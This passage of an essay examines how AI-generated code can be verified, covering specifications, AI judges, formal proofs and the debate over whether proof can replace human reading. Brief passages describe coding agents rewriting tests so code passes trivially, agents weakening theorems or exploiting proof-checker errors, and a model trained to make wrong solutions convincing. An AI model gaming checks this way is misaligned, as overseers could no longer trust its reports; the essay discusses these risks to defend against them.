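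Experts can also miss what a legible specification leaves out. Lahiri describes a two-line specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong," although a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test exposed the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

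### Agreement between implementations

Another way to test a program without knowing the right answers is to run two implementations on the same inputs and look for differences. Their agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when their mistakes are more independent. If each program is wrong on 1% of inputs and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.01 × 0.01, or one input in 10,000. If they make exactly the same errors, both will be wrong on 1%, and comparing them will reveal none of those errors. Programs that one model generates from one specification can be close to that worst case, as the shared misreadings of "maximum value" showed. Comparison works better when one implementation was developed separately, as GNU coreutils was for the project that regenerated it 46 times.

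### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM's AI team, founded in July 2025, forbids people to write or review code. Its agents therefore work only from specifications and scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish and what should happen. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase because, McCarthy writes, an agent can rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match the code, or rewrite the code to pass the test trivially. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective.

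An AI model judges the runs, and the team reports the result as "satisfaction":

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs.

Measuring satisfaction as a fraction of runs suits software that itself contains AI models and may reasonably respond in several ways, but it treats all failures alike. The product Willison saw manages people's permissions across connected services. If satisfaction is 99% over 1,000 runs, the ten failures could be clumsy messages, or they could give strangers access to the payroll.

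StrongDM's product depends on services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack, which carries messages. The company built working imitations of six services and can run thousands of scenarios an hour on them without usage limits or charges. These scenarios include failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. According to Willison, the team gave coding agents the full public documentation of each service and had them write an imitation. To keep the imitations faithful, the team required each one to work with the popular published libraries that other programs use to connect to the real service.

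The libraries are a good outside check because other people wrote them and many users depend on them. But they test only the functions they contain, and elsewhere a real service may not behave as documented. If Slack delivers two messages in an unexpected order and the imitation does not, the product can pass every scenario and still fail in real use. Occasional runs against the real services would catch some of these differences.

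McCarthy's essay doesn't report how often the resulting software failed or how often the judging model agreed with real users, so it is better evidence that a team can work this way than that the results are safe. The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate. Willison says he would be far less interested in the method at that price.

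### Judges that share the generator's errors

An AI judge is a useful oracle only if it has information that the generator lacked. Two models trained on much the same text are likely to lack the same information. Without a specification, the judge can only compare the code with its own assumptions about what the code should do, and if it shares a false assumption with the generator, it will approve the resulting mistake.

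In March 2026, Zietsman (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find violations of specialist rules. Each of five short programs contained one planted error, and four AI tools reviewed each program five times without being told the rule. The table shows how many of the five reviews found the error.

| Subject of the rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
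| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digits in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The medical rule comes from ICD-10-CM, the system American hospitals use to code diagnoses. Codes from V00 to Y99 record the external cause of an injury and can never be the principal diagnosis. If a patient breaks her wrist in a fall, the fracture must be coded first. One program broke this rule, and all twenty reviews missed the error. In the fuel program, the error swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and in all five reviews Claude said the swapped figures were official. Prewritten tests of the required behavior caught all five errors.

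The tests had an unfair advantage because whoever wrote them knew where the errors were. Zietsman planted the errors, so the experiment does not show that a model would have made them when writing the programs. It does show that reviewers from different companies can miss the same error, though the fuel row shows that a reviewer from another company sometimes helps. The medical rule is public, so newer models may well have learned it, but somebody would have to give them a shop's unpublished refund policy.

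Two of Zietsman's other results suggest what AI review is good for. Claude found five textbook programming errors in every review, and when the comments in some specialist programs happened to state the rule, it compared the code with the comments. A model that knows the requirement has something to check against, as StrongDM's judge does when a scenario spells out what should happen.

### What a formal proof adds

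A formal proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. If *P*(*x*) is the condition that an input must meet, *C* is the program and *Q*(*x*, *y*) is the condition that its output must meet, the proof shows that

for every *x*, if *P*(*x*) and *y* = *C*(*x*), then *Q*(*x*, *y*).

For the pricing program, *P* might require a known jurisdiction and quantities of at least one, and *Q* might define the correct discount, tax and total. The proof would then cover every such order, including the one in a million that random tests would miss. Testing can also cover every input when a program has as few as the authorization program does, and solvers can check much larger sets of access rules without trying each request.

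Some proofs establish only partial correctness, which means that the result is right if the program finishes. A sorting program that ran forever without sorting anything would still meet this standard.

A proof checker, which can be a fairly small program, confirms that each step follows from the ones before it, so people don't have to read the proof, and often couldn't. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used AI agents to verify part of a widely used compression library. For one function of 338 lines, the proof ran to 183,268 lines, or more than 500 for each line of code. Such a proof can be deleted and replaced with a newly generated one without losing any decisions. People still need to read the theorem's statement, because an error in the precondition *P* or the postcondition *Q* changes what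 is proved, and the checker will still accept the proof.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the theorem instead of finding the fault in the program. A team can prevent this by fixing the theorem before the agent starts and keeping it out of the agent's reach, much as StrongDM does with its scenarios. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) adds that the checker itself might fail. When researchers discuss new proofs, they now consider the possibility that an AI model exploited an error in the checker.

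### Proving the generator or checking each output

People can establish the correctness of generated code in two ways. They can show once that the generator always works,

for every specification *S*, *G*(*S*) satisfies *S*,

or they can check each artifact against its own specification, *V*(*A*, *S*) = PASS.

CompCert, a C compiler, is the best-known generator with a correctness proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Tolmach and Klaus outline how such a proof works. A compiler's developers show that it correctly translates each construct, such as an addition or a loop, and then extend this result to whole programs by induction, since every program is built from smaller constructs. Anyone who later compiles a program within the proof's scope benefits without proving anything new.

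Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers can qualify a code generator by documenting its requirements and testing it thoroughly for a particular use. They may then skip some of the checks otherwise required on the code it produces. Qualification gives strong evidence about a fixed version of the tool, but does not prove that every output is correct.

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a safety policy the recipient has chosen, for example that it never touches memory belonging to other programs. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient does not have to trust the supplier or know how the supplier produced the code. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the check fails and the recipient rejects the program,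 or the altered program still obeys the policy.

Only this second approach suits an AI model. A proof like CompCert's requires an exact definition of what every specification means, and ordinary English has no such definition. The proof must also cover the translation one construct at a time, but a model's translation comes from billions of learned numbers. Qualification works poorly for a model too. Tests of its earlier outputs give only statistical evidence about the next one, as with the ten pricing programs, and the vendor may replace the model within months. The makers of GeneXus could correct a mistake once for every program, but no one can do that with a model.

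As long as a model writes each program directly, somebody has to repeat the check every time the program is regenerated or edited. A team could avoid this by having the model write an ordinary, deterministic generator and proving that generator correct, but people would then again need a specification language with exact rules.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs were impractical for nearly all software because they took so much work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, written in about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years, and presents a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem,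 a company that specializes in formal methods.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds them huge numbers of generated inputs to make them crash. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes its input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the researchers automatically converted the tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input would make the program fail. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

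According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs have this scope:

- The compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code).
- The guarantee covers 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 MB.
- It holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

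*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length in its title, and OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude found hundreds of errors that years of testing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In some cases Claude had to repair a library before it could complete the proof, so the proof gives no guarantee to anyone still running the old version.

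This is a remarkable change in what proof can cover, but most of these proofs show only that a program avoids certain failures, whereas the seL4 proof covers what the system does. A pricing program that wrongly charged no tax would satisfy the same property if it exited normally. The property is still worth having because attackers often exploit memory errors to take over computers. The project went further in at least one case, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, another compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format.

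The proofs cover particular programs compiled for RISC-V, while most servers and laptops use other processors. A library compiled for one of those is a different program and needs its own proof. Leip (2026) announced a week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, what he believed to be the first published proof covering the whole execution of a Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs. He argues that proving the compiled program leaves less to trust than proving its source code, because a compiler error can no longer undermine the result. Keles agrees but calls what must still be trusted "huge," since it includes the models of the processor and of Linux.

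A library can also fail even when each of its functions is correct. One function might give its caller access to a block of memory and another might release that block, each as its specification requires. A program that calls them in the wrong order will then use memory that has already been released. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) addresses this with AI-assisted proofs about how calls interact as well as about single functions. The proofs established memory safety for 259 functions, but full functional correctness for only two components.

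Keles wants people to name the property that was proved and the program it was proved for, instead of calling software "formally verified." For the 123 libraries, the description would be "verified that these entry points do not crash," which is much more useful to someone deciding what else to check.

### Errors at the edges of a proof

Careful experts also write proofs that rely on false assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems with machine-checked proofs, each designed to keep several computers working together correctly. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The false assumptions were mostly about the places where verified code met unverified code. For example, a proof might depend on saved records being safely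 on disk, even though the unverified code that saves them ignores a disk error.

The verified parts still looked far more reliable than their surroundings, so the findings do not count against proof itself. They also show testers where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at those boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

When AI translates a program into a formal model and then proves things about the model, the translation adds another boundary. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook method from the original research paper. Its model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.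 Running the formal model and the program on the same inputs would reveal many of the differences. Proving properties of the compiled program directly, as in the 123 libraries, avoids this particular translation.

### How often AI-written specifications match the intent

As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more whether the theorem states what was intended. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines when a formal specification is faithful to an informal description. Let *R*ᵢ be the set of input-output pairs that the informal description allows, and *R*f the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is sound if it allows only pairs in *R*ᵢ (*R*f ⊆ *R*ᵢ), complete if it allows all of them (*R*ᵢ ⊆ *R*f), and faithful if the two sets are equal. A sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order is unsound, because it allows an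 empty list for any input. A specification that requires each total to be larger than the last is incomplete, because it forbids valid totals such as 20, 60, 60. Lahiri swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete", so readers need to check which convention a paper follows.

The researchers gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked for formal specifications instead of solutions. They turned each specification into a runnable check and tried it on the official test cases and on "hacks," inputs that competitors wrote to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models managed 51% to 58%, and often failed on problems they could solve correctly in code. Newer models would probably do better. But success rates fell as the researchers added test cases,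 so some of the specifications that passed are probably wrong too. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures the tests caught.

Training on this specific task helps a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) to write specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The share of problems for which at least one of four attempts succeeded rose from 14.3% to 84.3%, higher than that of any leading model they tested. This measure overstates how useful the model would be in practice, because a user without the tests would have to know which attempt to keep.

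Some errors in Wang and colleagues' exercises also got past several checks at once. Each exercise contains two versions of the required output condition, one written for proofs and one that a computer can run on examples. Wang and colleagues proved that the two versions agree for all 3,037 exercises, after correcting 31 in which attempting the proof exposed an error. Experts then reviewed 300 exercises and found nine in which both versions reflected the same misunderstanding. Counting other kinds of error, 22 of the 300 needed correction, although all had passed the tests and the AI judges.

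Even the reference answers in such benchmarks can be wrong. In October 2026, Nair, Liu and colleagues examined a published reference specification for the area of a triangle in *Beyond Type-checking*. Because of a misplaced condition, the specification restricted the area only when the side had length zero. For a side of 2 and a height of 3, it would accept an area of 999, whereas the AI-written specification correctly required 3. Scoring the model by its agreement with the reference would have penalized this correct answer.

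Nair and colleagues also built a specification that accepted every correct output in its tests and rejected every wrong one, but was useless because no input could meet its condition *P*. The theorem applies only when *P*(*x*) is true, so every program satisfies it. The researchers wrote this example themselves and did not measure how often models produce such specifications, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a case from a different benchmark. An AI model had to formalize the false claim that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It restricted *x* to whole numbers, none of which satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5, which made the false claim provable. A simple precaution is to check that at least a few ordinary inputs satisfy *P*.

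Translating the specification back into English can help detect such errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. By a separate language model's estimate, rules that failed had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. The check is therefore informative, but Amrollahi and colleagues warn that a rule can pass it and still be wrong. A model might read "at least $1,000" in the shop's discount rule as "more than $1,000," write that in English and then formalize it the same way again. The two logical versions would be equivalent, but both would wrongly deny the discount to an order for exactly $1,000.

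Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right. But the shop's owner can settle the discount rule without reading the logic, by saying whether an order for exactly $1,000 gets the discount. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, looks for such cases by finding inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs, then asks the user which output is correct. In a trial with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. It would have asked about the $1,000 order only if at least one of the programs had handled that order differently from the others.

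## Whether verification can replace human understanding

Suppose the shop obtains a machine-checked proof that its pricing program charges the right amount on every valid order. The owner could reasonably ask why anyone should still be able to read the program. The case for giving up reading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People read an artifact to be assured that it does what they want.
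2. A machine check gives better assurance of this than reading does.
3. The specification that the machine checks against is complete, and people understand it.
4. Therefore, nobody needs to read the artifact.

Premise 3 still requires people to understand the specification, so even if the argument is sound, they would need to know what the program must do, though they would not need to read it. The argument also works only if people read programs solely for assurance, but they read them for at least five purposes.

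### What a proof can do for a reader

A proof finds errors better than any reviewer can, if it covers the right property. It also helps when a customer contests a shop's bill. The shop can show her the discount and rounding rules from the specification along with her own figures, and the proof guarantees that the program followed those rules. Without the proof, the rules show only what the program was supposed to do. When a program has been proved fully correct, people can therefore rely on a readable specification to tell them what it does, even if they can't read the program itself.

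Verification also makes diagnosis easier. If bills come out wrong, the engineer can check the tax table, the incoming orders and the machine before the proved program. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, mentions a study that found bugs in the unverified parts of the CompCert compiler, and thinks the evidence suggests that verified code yields none.

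A proof helps less when the program has to change. If the shop introduces store credit, somebody must decide whether to subtract the credit before or after the discount, and the old proof doesn't help with that decision. Once the decision is in the specification, a new proof can confirm that the edited program follows it. No proof can check the intent behind a specification, such as whether the shop should give discounts at all.

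Premise 1 is too narrow, but a defender can repair it by arguing that people need some readable text for each of the five jobs, and that the specification can serve for all of them once a proof shows that the program meets it. The repaired argument depends heavily on premise 3.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked Premise 2 in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, when computer scientists had verified little beyond textbook algorithms. They argued that a written proof does not by itself make mathematicians believe a theorem. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it. Confidence grows if the theorem survives all this. Errors do get through at first. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before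 Heawood found the flaw.

De Millo and colleagues thought no such process could work for proofs about programs, which are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED." Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer has to take the message on faith. They added that the message would never appear for a real program.

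That prediction was wrong, as seL4 and the 123 libraries show. The point about faith is harder to dismiss. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, a set of letters the journal printed in November 1979, Leslie Lamport answered that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that nobody should decide the matter by "a general election." W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, which people trust without reading the machine code they produce.

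Maurer's reply is better because it identifies what people would be trusting. Thousands of proofs go through the same proof checker, so people have good reason to study it, attack it and compare it with rival checkers. This is much the same social process that De Millo and colleagues described, applied to the checker instead of to each proof. Maurer's reply also answers another letter, in which Harvey Abramson asked what would verify the verifier, and what would verify that. The regress can stop at a checker short enough for people to read. The checker therefore has to stay human-legible even if verification can replace human understanding everywhere else.

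A checker's verdict still explains nothing. De Millo and colleagues joked that anyone who ran into the hall to share a program verification would become a social pariah, and Maurer replied with a story about doing almost exactly that. A fellow expert could not work out why an eleven-line program for sorting 100 numbers ever stops. The program compares the numbers at positions *I* and *I* + 1. If they are in order it moves forward, and if not it swaps them and usually moves back, so *I* wanders up and down. Maurer had driven about a mile from the colleague's office when the answer came, which was to count every pair of numbers that is out of order, not only the neighboring ones. If *U* is that count, the quantity

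2*U* − *I* + 99

falls by at least 1 at each comparison and never drops below zero. It starts at 9,998 at most, so the program must stop within 10,000 comparisons. Maurer drove back to tell the colleague.

Both experts could read every line of that program but did not understand it until they had the proof. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) say that a traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. They expect computers to take over certification and people to keep doing the explaining. Premise 2 is only about certification, and a 20,000-line proof can be an excellent certificate even if a person reading it would not notice anything like Maurer's insight.

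### The gap between a proof and a machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. But a program is a causal model of such a structure, he said, and verification cannot completely guarantee how it will perform, even in theory. For example, a memory fault that flips a single bit could turn the shop's bill for $1,222.65 into one for $567.29, even if the pricing program had been proved correct.

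In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) refutes in a few lines the bare claim that program verification is impossible. Any program trivially meets a specification that is always true, so any program can be verified against one. This hardly affects the claim about performance, because a specification that every program meets guarantees nothing about any of them.

Paulson gives the more useful answer, which is that all applied mathematics concerns models. Newton's laws fail for electrons and black holes but were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Fetzer's argument therefore works only against somebody who would stop testing once a proof was complete, and the people who verify real systems keep testing. Gerwin Klein, who works on the seL4 kernel, told Paulson that its developers still test code that is assumed correct in the proof, configurations the proof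 does not cover, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

Premise 2 is also a comparison, and Fetzer's objection applies to both sides of it. Reading the pricing program line by line reveals no more about tonight's memory faults than the proof does. The objection is a reason to test on the actual machine and to have safeguards against failures. De Millo and colleagues gave a good warning about what they called the Titanic effect, in which people who feel sure that a system cannot fail remove its protections, so that when it does fail, the failure is massive. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, for example, had made no special provision for handling errors because they reasoned that verified programs should not have any.

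### How well people check

Experts do not reliably find errors by reading proofs or code. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, although both had a strong motive to find one and at least one proof was wrong. In the TiCoder trial that Lahiri describes, professional developers working without the tool correctly judged fewer than half of the AI-written programs.

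Clearer writing ought to help, and OpenAI tried to train for it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to reverse a loss of legibility in models' solutions to grade-school math problems. They trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that it would accept, and repeated the cycle. As training progressed, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky model's.

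The improvement suggests that a generator can learn to write for its checkers. The decline is at least as important, because it shows that training can also make wrong work more convincing to people. A reader who finds a solution clear has learned something about its style, but needs to know how the model was trained before treating clarity as a sign of correctness. This work is old, and arithmetic is much easier to check than software, but neither fact is a reason to trust reading more.

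Premise 2 is therefore true for any property that somebody has stated precisely. But a person reading without a checklist can still notice a problem that nobody thought to state, which matters more when the specification is less complete.

### Specifications as long as programs

Joshua Turner, in another of the 1979 letters, argued that a complete specification only moves the problem to the specification itself. Before a machine can check a program against a specification, somebody must write the specification in machine-readable form. Turner thought this would be just another program, about as long as the original and as likely to contain mistakes. The verifier could then show that two encodings of the requirement agree, but not that either one is what people wanted. Checking the specification against a third text would raise the same question about that text.

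A specification can be much shorter than the program it describes. The requirements for sorting fit in three or four lines, however intricate the routine, because they describe the result and leave out the method. Some specifications have to be long. De Millo and colleagues mention the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for uphill and downhill. Unless the rates follow a pattern, no complete specification can be shorter than the list of them.

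A long specification can still be understandable. A payroll clerk can check a table of 3,000 rates one row at a time, over several weeks if necessary, and colleagues can share the work. The same rates scattered through machine code would be almost impossible to check. Long specifications are hard to understand mostly when their parts interact, because somebody has to know which combinations to ask about. For example, three rules apply at once when a driver's route is uphill, at night and on a public holiday.

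Maurer conceded that nobody can prove what users want. He expected the bugs in verified programs to resemble a union's work-to-rule, in which everybody follows the instructions to the letter. A verified program might mail a check for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it.

### A bank whose code nobody read line by line

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, tried the replacement argument in practice on transfers between bank accounts. ChatGPT wrote the program, a simulation with three customers and six accounts, and nobody inspected the code line by line. Farchi reviewed the specification instead, along with a proof that no transfer changes the total amount of money. If *B*(*a*) is the balance of account *a* before a transfer and *B*′(*a*) the balance after it, then

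Σ *B*′(*a*) = Σ *B*(*a*),

because one account loses the amount that another gains. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, the program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the property and its proof stayed the same. That is a fair answer to Turner, since one short line can constrain a program of any length.

Requiring a constant total constrains the program very loosely, however. A program that took money from the payee and gave it to the payer would also keep the total constant. The AI's own formal contract for transfers named the customer making the transfer but did not require that customer to own the account, so anyone could spend anyone else's money. Farchi found this omission by reading the contract. The proof could not expose it, because the total is the same no matter whose money moves.

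The proof also has a gap that the published review does not mention. It treats the two accounts as different, but nothing in the specification requires them to be. Suppose Ana transfers $30 from an account holding $100 to that same account. The contract then requires her balance to be both $70 and $130. A program that calculated both new balances before storing either could leave her with $130, and the bank would have created $30. The simulation's running check on the total never failed, so the generated program presumably handles or avoids this case. A proof checker would have rejected the proof until somebody dealt with the case, which favors premise 2. But a careful author could miss it even in a one-page specification, which counts against premise 3.

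Farchi acknowledges a larger limitation. The proofs concern the specification and the runtime checks concern observed runs, so neither establishes that the generated code implements the specification, a step Farchi left to the AI. The same person also wrote the specification and judged from the program's logs whether the output was right. The experiment shows that reviewing a specification can find real faults early, but it did not include the machine check that premise 2 assumes, so anyone relying on the program would be trusting ChatGPT as well as the specification.

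### Reading a program in translation

Instead of reading generated code or ignoring it, people can read a faithful translation. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to turn a generated Python program into structured English. It highlights lines that may not match the user's request and shows the user questions about them. The tool translates mostly by fixed rules, so it is much less likely than a model to produce a plausible falsehood like the one about dropped fractions. The rules work poorly for calls to software libraries, so a model words those parts, and a mistake there could mislead the reader.

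Before building it, Yuan and colleagues studied about 200 bugs from each of two AI models. Experienced programmers judged that people could recognize 82% of one model's bugs and 83% of the other's from the English version alone. The largest group of these, 44% to 47%, came from requests that left something unspecified. For example, a program might silently return a substitute value when the user expected an error message. Checking the program against the request could not have settled such cases, because the request did not cover them. A person reading the English version could notice the gap by seeing how the program had filled it.

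This is a serious problem for premise 3. Gaps in a specification are hard to find by reading it, and a description of the finished program is one of the better places to look for them.

The tool raised the share of tasks that ended in a correct program from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Most of the users in that evaluation were simulated by an AI model that was given the reference solution, which real users would not have. In the main study with real users, eight people worked on eight tasks, and their success rate with the tool was between the simulated results for the two models. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

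For a complicated algorithm, such as a sorting function, the tool also shows the user a few properties of the result instead of every step. The user confirms that the properties are right, and a checker searches for inputs that violate them. The user never reads Python, but the program is still human-legible by the definition used here, which allows people to use reasonable tools.

### Mathematics after unsurveyable proofs

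Mathematicians debated whether verification could replace human understanding before programmers did. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem with the help of a computer, which checked far more cases than a person could follow. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians could survey a traditional proof, meaning they could go through all of it and see for themselves that it worked. He argued that because nobody could survey this one, accepting it meant relying partly on something like an experiment, in this case the successful run of a computer program. Paul Teller replied a year later that surveying is how people find out that they have a proof, not part of what makes it a proof.

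Teller seems to be right about certification. Kempe's argument was entirely surveyable, and it was wrong. Computers have since checked a fully formal proof of the four-color theorem, which leaves much less to take on trust than the original calculation did. Asperti and colleagues describe a similar case, Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. After three years, the referees believed the proof was correct but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to verify it formally, which succeeded in 2014.

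Mathematicians have accepted such proofs but still ask for understanding. In 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require authors to demonstrate it with a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the requirement to AI tools, which now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone studies them. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible and give the talk themselves, although AI may help with the slides. The paper must still contain every proof, so the video adds no evidence that the result is true, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

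Some of this is specific to conferences. People go to STOC to meet, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions wastes the audience's time, whereas a pricing program has no audience. The committee also had to handle many more submissions. STOC's public list shows 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. The committee calls the rules experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the videos reveal who understands what.

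However, whenever someone asks the people responsible for a program to change it, they face the same questions that authors must be ready for: why does this problem matter, and what should come next? They cannot answer either question with a correct proof.

### A sorting routine and a pension system

Suppose a model writes a sorting routine in machine code that no expert can follow but that runs twice as fast as any readable one. A machine-checked proof shows that the routine always produces a correct, stable sort, finishes within a stated number of steps and changes nothing else in memory.

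All three premises hold well enough here. Programmers can understand the whole specification in a few minutes, and its meaning has been stable for decades. No decision exists only in the code. If the routine ever proves unsuitable, a company can replace it without finding out how it worked. Researchers would want to know what makes it so fast, much as Maurer's colleague wanted to know why the loop stopped, but the people who use the routine don't need to know, so nobody needs to read the code.

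Now imagine a pension system that is just as unreadable and just as thoroughly proved. Its specification defines the annual pension as

final salary × years of service ÷ 60.

Ana has worked for 30 years and earns $48,000, so she would receive $24,000 a year. Next year, a new law will let people work half-time before they retire. Ana plans to do this for her 31st year, at a salary of $24,000. Her pension then depends on what the formula means:

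| Reading of the formula | Salary | Years | Annual pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salary she actually earned last | $24,000 | 31 | $12,400 |
| The full-time salary, with a full year's credit | $48,000 | 31 | $24,800 |
| The full-time salary, with half a year's credit | $48,000 | 30.5 | $24,400 |

While everyone worked full-time, the three readings gave the same result, so nobody had to choose among them. If the system uses the last salary on record, it will cut Ana's pension almost in half, even though the proof will still be valid.

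If the specification is complete and legible, an official can find the phrase "final salary," see that the new law makes it ambiguous, and get a decision on its meaning. A model can then write a new program and prove that it meets the specification, and nobody has to read the old one. The replacement argument still holds in this case, but only because somebody knew the pension rules well enough to see that a change in working hours affected a definition of salary. Naur doubted that documents alone could give anyone that ability.

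Suppose instead that the theorem covers only a conservation property like Farchi's, for example that the fund's payments always match its accounts. The rule for final salary then exists only in the unreadable program. Officials would have to work it out by running the program on made-up employees, and could easily forget to include one who works half-time. A complete specification would not help them if it were as hard to read as the code.

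Changes like this are common. Richard Hill's 1979 letter cites a survey of 69 data-processing organizations, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17% of that time, so eliminating every bug would have saved about 8% of all staff hours. Enhancements that users had asked for took 40% of that time, or about 19% of all staff hours. AI has surely changed how long both kinds of work take since then, but what users want and what the law requires still change.

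Pension rules are also unusually hard to discard. People who have already retired normally keep the terms they retired on, so each reform adds a set of rules, and the old ones stay in force until the last person they cover has died. A clerk who joins the fund at 25 this year could still be drawing a pension in 2090. Even if the program is rewritten every month, its specification will by then have been accumulating rules for more than sixty years, and someone will have to be able to tell the clerk which rules apply to her.

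## Configurations and access rules

A configuration is the set of values a program or machine reads to determine how to behave, such as which database to use, how long to keep logs or who may sign in. It is the clearest mixed case, because nobody can tell from the text whether it is a regenerated artifact or an accumulating one.

Suppose a line in the configuration of the shop's web server sets it to cut off any request that takes longer than 30 seconds. A template may rewrite that line whenever the shop updates the server, in which case the line only copies what the template specifies. The same line could instead be one that an engineer typed in 2019 and three colleagues have since adjusted, in which case it is the only record of what they settled on.

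Many teams now describe all their servers, networks and storage in files, a practice engineers call infrastructure as code. A tool reads the files and creates what they describe. Shaw (2026) points out in *Compared to What?* that a mistake in such a file takes effect exactly as written, so a file that mistakenly sets a storage folder to public makes that folder public.

### Drift and server replacement

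Drift is the difference that builds up between the configuration a team has on record and the one its machines use. Suppose a team runs twenty servers built from one template. When one server runs out of memory, an engineer logs in and raises its limit from 2 GB to 4 GB, but the template still lists 2 GB. After a few years of such repairs, no two servers are quite alike, and a fault on one may be impossible to reproduce on another.

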